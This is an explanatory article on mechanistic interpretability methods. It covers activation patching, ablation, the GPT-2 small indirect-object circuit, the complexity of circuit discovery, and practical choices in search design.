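# Choosing where to intervene in a network with too many combinations to test

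## What an intervention site is and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by breaking down its internal computation. One of its main tools is the intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, sets one internal part to a value it would not otherwise have taken, lets the rest of the computation continue, and checks how the output changes. Observing the part in a normal run is easier but can only show that its activity correlates with a behavior, while an intervention shows whether the behavior depends on it.

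A *site* is a part that a researcher can force in this way. Even a small language model has well over a hundred coarser sites and tens of thousands of finer ones, and a behavior usually depends on several of them together. Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding which sites or groups of sites to test.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still popular for experiments because it is small, the list has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at a given position is always the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers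 have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. The layers communicate through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own.

Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. *Attention heads* move information between positions. For example, a head can take information from the vector at an early word and add it to the vector at the last word. *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers* work on each position separately and pass its vector through a bank of neurons. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the layer's output is exactly the sum of the heads' outputs, so it makes sense to change one head and leave the others in its layer unchanged. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one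 score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it as the next token.

The network can be represented as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the now usual form, in which the nodes are heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second reads what the first has written to the residual stream. Information only moves forward, so the graph has no loops. The graph is dense because a component can read from every earlier layer through the residual stream, not only from the layer just before it.

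A site can be a node of this graph, an edge, or something coarser or finer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP layer or a head, and single neurons. The same head at two words can count as two sites. Testing an edge requires a more careful procedure, *path patching*, in which the researcher lets a change reach one chosen receiver and shields the other components from it.

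### The recurring example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

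The usual output measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over more than 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means the model gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other. Subtracting also cancels effects unrelated to the task that raise both logits equally, such as a component making names in general more likely.

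GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. The published *circuit*, meaning the set of sites that together produce the behavior, contains 26 of them. It is easiest to follow from the output backward:

- Three *name movers*, in the late layers, attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Four *S-inhibition heads* feed the name movers a signal about the repeated name (the S is for subject), mostly about its position, which turns the name movers' attention away from it.
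- Three *duplicate-token heads* and four *induction heads* detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and they supply the S-inhibition heads.
- Two *previous-token heads* supply the induction heads in turn, by marking each word with the word before it.
- Two *negative name movers* push against the correct name, perhaps, as Wang and colleagues speculate, because hedging makes the model's mistakes less costly.
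- Eight *backup name movers* contribute little as long as the regular name movers work, and take over when a researcher removes them.

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the last group. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

### Removing a value

Removing a head is not straightforward, because the layers after it still need an input value from it. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a site's contribution, and it has three common forms.

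*Zero ablation* sets the site's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. If a head always writes roughly the same large vector, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it then disrupts computations unrelated to the behavior under study. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to *mean ablation*, which replaces the site's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set used the same sentence templates, with three unrelated names in place of the original two. The average therefore keeps the information these sentences share, such as that a name belongs in this spot, but drops which name it was and whether it had occurred before. *Resample ablation* replaces the site's output with its value from another prompt.

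If the researcher chooses that other prompt to match the first in all but one detail, resample ablation becomes *activation patching*, the field's main method. Older papers also call it causal tracing or interchange intervention.

### One patching test, step by step

The test needs a pair of prompts. The *clean* prompt shows the behavior, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The *corrupted* prompt is a matched sentence that does not show it. Here, it is enough to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John". Both prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

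1. Run the network on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, Mary minus John.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the value of every site.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite its value with the stored one from the corrupted run, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Read the new logit difference. The change from step 1 is the *effect* of the site.

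In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for a software library widely used in this research, the clean runs average +3.55 over eight prompts of this kind and the corrupted runs average −3.55. The two averages are mirror images because each prompt serves as the corrupted version of its partner. If patching one head lowered the clean average from 3.55 to 2.84, it would have moved the output by 0.71, a tenth of the distance between the two averages.

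A patching result reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, mention a Mary and a John, and call for a name at the end. Sites that handle only these shared features take nearly the same value in both runs, so swapping the values has almost no effect, even if the model can't answer without those sites. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over plain ablation mainly because of this selectivity.

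### The two directions

The procedure also works the other way round. The researcher stores the values of the clean run, runs the corrupted prompt, and restores a single clean value in it. The question is now how much of the right answer comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define activation patching in this direction and put the result on a common scale:

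share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. A site that restores nothing scores 0, and one that restores the behavior completely scores 1. Scores can fall outside that range because some heads make the correct answer less likely.

Putting a corrupted value into a clean run is called *noising*, and putting a clean value into a corrupted run is called *denoising*. Noising tests whether the site's usual value is necessary for the behavior, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two toy circuits in which sites A and B feed a third site, C.

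In the first circuit, C works only if A *and* B both carry the right value. Noising either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds all three sites. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. In the second circuit, C works if A *or* B carries the right value. Restoring either one brings the behavior back, but noising only one has no visible effect because the other still carries the right value. A researcher who tests in only one direction will miss A and B in one of the two circuits, and does not know beforehand which kind the network contains. The name movers and their backups resemble the second kind, though the backups compensate only partly.

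Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, regards a successful restoration as much the stronger evidence of the two, since a single value that flips the whole answer must carry the relevant information. That seems right, but restoration also makes late sites look more important than they are. The stored output of a name mover comes from a run on the clean sentence, so it already contains the results of the earlier duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads. Restoring it can repair the answer without repairing any of those heads, and the test doesn't reveal that they exist.

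### What a test costs and what it leaves behind

All sites share the same two initial runs. After that, each test takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output, for each prompt pair. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one pair takes 144 patched runs, which requires little compute. The number of runs grows with the number of prompts and with how finely the network is divided into sites. *PatternMiner* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on mathematical problems, reports scanning 96 heads and six MLP layers over 320 prompt pairs in both directions, or about 65,000 patched runs.

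Testing sites one at a time measures the effect of each site alone, with the rest of the network in its ordinary state. Testing every group of sites takes far more runs, because the number of groups doubles with each site added. The single-site effects also don't settle what a group will do. For example, if patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the same patch may have a different effect once a head upstream has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single-site tests generally cannot determine whether it does.

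A patch also lasts for only one run. The software attaches a small function to the chosen site, overwrites the value as it passes, and then detaches the function. The model's weights don't change, so the next prompt runs normally and a badly chosen patch wastes only one forward pass. Rewriting the weights, or silencing a group of cells in a living brain, takes far more effort and may be impossible to undo, so the site has to be much better chosen beforehand.

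### Scoring a set of sites

A researcher who proposes a set of sites as the circuit can test the set as a whole in two natural ways.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the behavior that survives when the researcher intervenes on every site *outside* the set, so that the circuit has to manage by itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula for it, in which each score is the average of the output measure over many prompts:

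faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio. When they mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46. They measured this with every MLP layer intact, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLP layers after the first.

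*Removal effect* is the opposite test. The researcher intervenes on the set itself, leaves everything else running, and measures how much of the behavior disappears.

A set can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which can do the whole task. One circuit alone has perfect faithfulness, but removing it doesn't affect the model's performance because the other is still there.

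A set of edges can also be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, ranked the edges of four models by estimated importance and replaced the values on the top 20 with corrupted ones. This left less than a tenth of the behavior in all four models. Yet the sets of edges that could sustain the behavior by themselves were often large and spread across the model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

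## Why testing every combination is out of reach

Testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes little compute. There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, which is still manageable, but larger sets soon become too numerous to test. The table shows how long the tests would take on an imaginary machine that runs a million a second.

| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Time at a million tests a second |
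|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 10,296 | a hundredth of a second |
| 3 | 487,344 | half a second |
| 10 | 8 × 10^14 | 24 years |
| 26 | 3 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^14 years |
| any number | 2^144, or 2 × 10^43 | 7 × 10^29 years |

Even if a researcher knew in advance that the name-picking circuit has 26 heads, trying every set of that size would take 900 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each additional site doubles the number of subsets. In a year, the imaginary machine could test every subset of 44 sites, while one a thousand times faster could test every subset of 54.

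Heads are also a coarse way to divide the network. The MLP layers of GPT-2 small contain 36,864 neurons, which form 679 million pairs and more than 8 trillion triples. The number of possible subsets of these neurons has over 11,000 digits. If we intervene on connections instead, there are 9,504 from one head to another in a later layer, and the number of possible subsets has 2,861 digits.

A search can be feasible even when the number of candidates is huge. For example, there are exponentially many ways to link a set of towns by road, but simple algorithms find the cheapest one quickly. A search for the right set of sites can fail because the test results carry too little information, or because working out the answer takes too long even for someone who can read every weight.

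### When a failed test rules out only one set

Suppose there are N candidate sets of sites, and a behavior breaks only when the researcher removes one exact set. Removing any other set, larger or smaller, leaves the output unchanged. The researcher sees only whether the output changed.

1. Until the researcher hits the hidden set, every test gives the same result, "no change". A search strategy picks the next test from the results so far. Since those are all identical, the strategy amounts to a fixed list of sets to try in order.
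2. Each "no change" eliminates the set just tested and leaves every other candidate possible.
3. The hidden set may be the last one on the list. In the worst case the researcher therefore needs N − 1 tests, after which only one candidate is left.

If every candidate is equally likely, the hidden set is on average halfway down the list, whatever the order of testing. Picking sets at random is no better, since that only puts the list in a random order. Finding a hidden set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small would take about 1.5 × 10^28 tests on average.

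This difficulty depends heavily on the behavior breaking only when the removed heads match the hidden set exactly, because a test that removes almost the right set then gives the same result as one that removes none of it. If the behavior also breaks when other heads are removed along with the hidden set, the researcher can start by removing all 144 heads and put them back one at a time. If the behavior returns when a head goes back in, that head belongs to the hidden set and the researcher takes it out again. Otherwise it stays in. After 144 tests, only the hidden set is still removed.

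Real networks presumably fall somewhere in between. Most tests give a graded result, such as a change in the logit difference, rather than a yes or no. But backups can hide much of the effect of removing a component, as they did for the name movers.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

A researcher studying an open model can inspect the whole network as well as test it, so a clever enough program might be able to compute the important set from the weights. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such a program can be fast. It studies multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of neurons arranged in layers), with single neurons as the sites.

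They turned the informal goals of circuit research into precise questions. Most have a *local* version, about given inputs, and a *global* version, about every possible input. The table lists the main questions, where u is the maximum number of neurons.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most u neurons produce the model's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
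| Ablation: can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can at most u values from a run on another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: is there a set of at most u neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any u neurons from a given region? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
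| Counting: how many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

An algorithm counts as fast here if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in NP has one (P = NP), which few researchers believe.

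For problems in coNP, a "no" answer can be easily checked. For example, one set of neurons whose removal changes the output proves that a network is not robust, but there is no similarly short proof that it is robust. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions. Adolfi and colleagues included counting because a blind search might do well if good circuits were common, but finding out whether they are common is also hard.

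Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. Its problems have the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree?", so even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes the class as NP with access to a machine that solves NP problems instantly.

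The proof that finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-hard starts from the *clique* problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. For k = 4, we can build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair neuron fires only if the neurons for both people fire. The output neuron fires only if at least six pair neurons fire.

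In a circuit of at most 12 neurons that still makes the output fire, two neurons are the input and output and at least six represent pairs of acquaintances, which leaves at most four for people. Four people form only six pairs, so all of them must know one another. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits in every network would therefore also quickly find cliques of any size.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global questions helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows the same gap for inputs instead of internal sites. A classifier of handwritten digits reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 are needed to do so over all 4.3 billion possible combinations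 of values. Simas could establish the figure for all combinations only because the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the possible inputs into a manageable number of groups.

### Shallow networks, small circuits and rough answers

The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow. The clique network has four layers, one input, one output and no connection weight above 1, however many people are in the group.

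Limiting the size of the circuit helps only when the limit is very low. A researcher looking for u neurons among n can try every set of that size, but the number of sets grows roughly as n^u. An algorithm would be much better if its running time grew only as a fixed power of n, even if it grew very quickly with u, as in 2^u × n². Problems with such algorithms are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit, or a set to ablate, is *W[1]-hard* even when both the network's depth and u count as parameters. Theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem has such an algorithm. The patching question is W[2]-hard, which makes such an algorithm at least as unlikely.

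Approximate answers are also hard to find. For ablation and patching, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size, even a thousand times. The result for sufficient circuits is somewhat weaker. It rules out algorithms that can get as close to the minimum as one likes given more computing time, but an algorithm that always stays within, say, twice the minimum might still exist. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that the problems remain hard for randomized algorithms that are allowed occasional mistakes.

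These results depend on unproved but widely held assumptions, mainly P ≠ NP and, for the results on restricted networks and some of those on approximation, that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. None of them depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about running times that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. NP-hardness rules out polynomial time but, as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, gives no information about how much slower the best algorithm must be, and researchers had used the hypothesis to study that question.

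The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one reason to believe the assumption about W[1]. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the hypothesis implied that the time needed to find a clique of k people grows almost as steeply as the time needed to try every group of k. That bound is now unsupported, though nobody has shown that finding cliques is fixed-parameter tractable. The new algorithm also has no practical use for circuit search. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

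### Goals within reach

Some weaker problems do have fast algorithms. The most useful is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. Its other neurons may be superfluous.

The algorithm is a binary search, and it works equally well with heads. Removing none of the 144 heads preserves the behavior and removing all of them destroys it, so if they are removed one by one in some order, at some point one more removal must destroy it. The search starts by removing the first 72 heads. If the behavior survives, it tries the first 108, and if not, the first 36. It keeps halving the gap until it finds an m where removing the first m heads preserves the behavior and removing the first m + 1 does not. This takes about eight tests, or 16 for all 36,864 neurons. The heads that remain after the first m removals form the circuit, and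 head m + 1 is the essential one.

The guarantee is weak because an unlucky order can leave a hundred heads that do nothing in the circuit. In practice, the circuit's quality depends mostly on the order, which can be any ranking that puts the least important sites first. The same search works for patching.

Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what existing methods achieve. A common automated procedure tests the network's components one at a time and discards those whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably doesn't find minimal circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the method's settings.

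Two other questions are tractable. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is easy because a researcher can test each neuron separately. Robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the suspected region. A region of 20 heads has 1,048,576 subsets, whatever the size of the network around it, and a researcher running a hundred tests a second could test them all in about three hours. Exhaustive search is therefore a realistic last step once another method has produced a shortlist.

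### Circuits that come with a proof

An ordinary patching test can't guarantee anything about inputs the researcher didn't try. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) developed algorithms that prove a circuit's faithfulness for whole regions of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A *verifier*, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then determines whether any input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. They use a second version of this setup to certify that the circuit keeps working when the removed sites take any values that inputs in the region could produce. This addresses the worry that replacing those sites' values with zero or the average is arbitrary.

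Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks. For handwritten digits, circuits found by testing sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons and took 0.3 seconds each to find, but only 19% of them held over the whole region of slightly altered images. The certified circuits all held, by construction, and were not much larger, averaging 15.8 neurons, but each took about ten minutes to find. For small color photographs, where the sites were convolutional filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image), 46.5% of the sampled circuits held, and each certified circuit took about 50 minutes. The average certified circuit had between 5 and 66 sites, depending on the classifier and on what they certified.

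They also distinguish four degrees of minimality, which they illustrate with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and a constant 0, where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six results by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one essential component. The first five components together are an example.
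- In a *locally minimal* circuit, every component is essential by itself. The first three qualify, since removing any one of them changes the output. But the second and third cancel each other, and removing both does no harm.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, no group of components can go either. The second and fourth components, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, form such a circuit.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest one possible, here the first component alone.

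For n sites, binary search reaches the first degree with about log₂ n tests, and repeated passes over the sites reach the second with at most about n² tests. A single pass of n tests reaches the third if faithfulness is *monotonic*, which means that a faithful circuit stays faithful when sites are added. The same property made the hidden set easy to find in 144 tests. The toy network lacks it, because adding the second component to the first spoils the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying both kinds of robustness at once guarantees monotonicity under certain conditions on the regions.

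Searching for small sets of sites whose removal breaks every circuit gives a lower limit on circuit size, because any faithful circuit must contain at least one site from each set. In some runs, the circuits already found were exactly that size, so they were provably the smallest.

The method relies mainly on the verifier, which also limits the size of network it can handle. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, and their experiments include no language model. A fully proven circuit of this kind is still out of reach for a network like GPT-2 small.

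### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness results concern worst cases. They show that no fast algorithm works for every network, using networks designed to be difficult. Nobody has proved that the circuits in GPT-2 small are hard to find, and Wang and colleagues found a fairly faithful one largely by hand, although they couldn't show that it was the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but argue that the evidence so far is against it, citing circuits that turn out to be unfaithful or larger than necessary and methods that give conflicting results. This evidence seems weak, since two methods can also give conflicting results because they use different ablations or output measures. Their stronger point is about redundancy: if many circuits in a network can do the same job, it is easier to find one of them,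 but unclear which one explains the behavior.

The results imply that a method much faster than exhaustive search must either use some property of the specific network or aim for a weaker goal. Current methods rely mainly on four such properties.

- Only a few sites matter. If most of the 144 heads have no effect on a behavior, a researcher can remove many at once and learn about all of them from one result, which is the idea behind sparse recovery.
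- Effects nearly add up. If they added exactly, 144 single tests would predict the effect of all 2^144 subsets. Barceló and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs. In a network with no hidden layers, each input contributes separately to the score, so the smallest change that flips the decision consists of the inputs with the largest contributions. With hidden layers, finding the smallest change is NP-complete. Backups and other interactions between sites are where additivity fails in real models.
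- The output changes smoothly when a site's value changes a little. The slope at the current value then predicts the effect of an intervention, and a computer can calculate the slopes for all sites together. The prediction gets worse as the change gets larger.
- The graph is known. A head can only affect components that come after it, which rules out more than half of the 20,592 ordered pairs of heads as possible connections. A researcher can also start at the output and work backward, looking at each step only for sites that feed the ones already found.

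## Setting up the search and testing sites one at a time

Before testing any site, a researcher has to decide how to measure the behavior, which prompt pairs to run, how finely to divide the network, and how much computing time to spend. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers choose a behavior, a dataset and a measure, choose the units, and patch until they have removed everything they can. They then repeat the process with slightly different prompts or finer units. The early choices largely determine which sites the patching can find.

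### The output measure

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct name. Its effect on the logit difference is about 2, however much the other heads contribute. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The same 2 raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but raises 27% to 73%. Ranking heads by their effect on probability therefore favors those that happen to act when the probability is near 50%. Measures of whether the right answer comes first, such as accuracy, are even worse, because a head that contributes a tenth of what is needed may show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for exploring, and find accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit.

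The logit difference can mislead too. A corrupted run strongly favors the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model also pulls the score back toward zero. If a patch moves the logit difference from −3.55 to −1, it seems to have restored 36% of the behavior, even if it only made the model less confident overall. Looking at the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

Removing the negative name movers raises the logit difference, so a search that keeps only the heads whose removal lowers it will discard them. The *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, increases with a change in either direction. But it covers the model's whole output, so it also reflects changes unrelated to the two names.

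The measure can be something inside the network. If a researcher measures how strongly a name mover attends to "Mary", the search will find the heads that steer that name mover. Computing another measure takes little compute compared with a forward pass, so it makes sense to record several and see where their results differ.

### The prompt pairs

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. The table applies Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and shows only the names.

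| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer and its position | Sites that carry either one |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer, but not its position | Sites that carry the name itself |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Sites that detect the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | Nearly every site involved |

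In both prompts in the second row, the repeated name is the second of the two names. The S-inhibition heads mainly signal the position of the repeated name, so their values should be nearly the same in both runs, and patching them should have very little effect. A researcher who used only this kind of pair could easily conclude, wrongly, that these heads don't matter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with small changes, which help identify what each site tracks, and confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything.

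The number of pairs also matters, because a site's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effects of the connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With that much variation, an average over 10 random pairs is off by about 16% of the effect, and an average over 100 by about 5%. These averages are accurate enough to find the strongest sites but not to rank those near a cutoff.

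Méloux and colleagues also resampled their datasets at random and repeated a whole circuit search, based on estimated effects, each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), however, reports that different phrasings can produce substantially different circuits, and nobody can try every phrasing.

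An average can also hide a site completely. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found a few sites that responded only to one particular name, so these sites had a large effect on some prompts but a small one on average. The effect of a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half averages to zero, unless the researcher takes absolute values before averaging.

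### One dataset, several mechanisms

Averaging over a dataset assumes that the network handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this is false. They took two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, performs by different mechanisms. The tasks were addition and *entity binding*, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model names the object in a given box. They searched for a circuit on each task and on an equal mixture of both, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

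| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful as both specialized ones, so you can't tell from its faithfulness that it combines two mechanisms. Its connections overlap with both circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

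Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as name-picking sentences with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. Four of the 7 were name-picking pairs. In one of the one-way failures, a circuit found on prompts asking for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

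Only the seven pairs are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. In the 86 one-way cases, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. Circuits that look different can also do the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from prompts that differed in how common their words were. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range, but they improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Testing whether a circuit transfers is therefore more informative than comparing lists of connections.

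Rai and colleagues propose a remedy, *data-driven circuit discovery*, which sorts the prompts before the search. They estimate how much each connection matters for each prompt, group prompts with similar estimates, and search for a circuit in each group. When they mixed name-picking and copying prompts for GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

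The results within single tasks were weaker. The method largely separated the prompts in all seven of the clearest cases, but the circuits divided cleanly along the same lines in only four, compared with two for random groups. The method was not consistently better than random grouping for the other 129 pairs. In these tests, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the known number of variants, which a researcher with unlabeled prompts would not know. The grouping seems most useful as a source of hypotheses. A simpler precaution is to split the prompts by template and check that the circuit from each part works on the others before averaging them.

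### The unit and the cost of an exact sweep

Testing a coarse unit can combine the effects of two functions into one number. In a small model that completes Python documentation, for example, one attention head does one job at one token position and a different job at another. Conmy and colleagues treated the head as a single site across all positions, so they could not tell the two jobs apart.

Each head can also be split into its three inputs. The *query* determines what the head looks for, the *key* determines how well each word matches, and the *value* determines what the head copies. Changing a name mover's query can redirect its attention, while changing its value alters what it copies from the same word.

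The best unit to search over depends partly on how the researcher will use the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers a search over heads and MLP layers and a slower one over neurons. It includes the slower search because its tools for compressing and retraining models act on individual neurons.

The most direct search is an *exact sweep*, which patches every site on every prompt pair. It takes one patched run per site for each pair, plus the two initial runs for that pair. For 144 heads and 100 pairs, that means 14,400 patched runs. The table shows how long a sweep over other units takes in GPT-2 small at a hundred runs a second, using the 14-token example sentence. The figure for connections comes from the graph of Conmy and colleagues, which separates queries, keys and values.

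| Unit | Sites | Runs for 100 pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 1,200 | 12 seconds |
| Head | 144 | 14,400 | 2.4 minutes |
| Head at one token | 2,016 | 201,600 | 34 minutes |
| Connection | 32,923 | 3.3 million | 9 hours |
| Neuron | 36,864 | 3.7 million | 10 hours |
| Neuron at one token | 516,096 | 52 million | 6 days |

An exact sweep is therefore practical for most purposes in a model this small, but not in a large one. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each neuron counts once per token, so a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron sites. Even at a hundred runs a second, which is unrealistically fast for such a model, a sweep would take about ten months for a single prompt pair.

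If there are many prompt pairs, a researcher can save runs by testing the most promising sites on more pairs than the rest. Kramár and colleagues describe a scheme that alternates between testing every remaining site on one more pair and fully testing the sites that look strongest so far. In a simple version for GPT-2 small, testing all 144 heads on 10 pairs and then the best 20 on the other 90 would take 3,240 runs (1,440 + 1,800) instead of 14,400. However, a head that matters on only a few prompts may not rank among the best 20.

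Leaving an important site off such a shortlist (a *false negative*) is a more serious error than including an unimportant one. A few extra runs of the exact tests will show that an unimportant site has little effect, but a missed site goes unnoticed, because finding it would take the tests that the shortlist was meant to avoid. When there are too few runs for a full sweep, it is therefore usually better to use them on a longer shortlist than on measuring a short one very precisely.

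### From coarse to fine

Another way to save runs is to start with large units and divide only the promising ones. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can patch all the heads of each layer together, which takes 12 tests, and then test the 36 heads of the best three layers one by one. This takes 48 tests per prompt pair instead of 144, or, for 100 pairs, 4,800 runs instead of 14,400.

The shortcut fails when heads in the same layer cancel each other. Suppose patching one head lowers the logit difference by 0.9 and patching another in the same layer raises it by 0.8. If the effects are additive, patching the whole layer lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. The layer doesn't rank in the top three, so the researcher never tests two of the most influential heads in the network. This could easily happen in GPT-2 small, where one of the three name movers is in the same layer as one of the two negative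 name movers. A layer with many weak heads can also outrank a layer with one strong head. Twelve heads with effects of 0.05 each total 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from a layer with a single active head.

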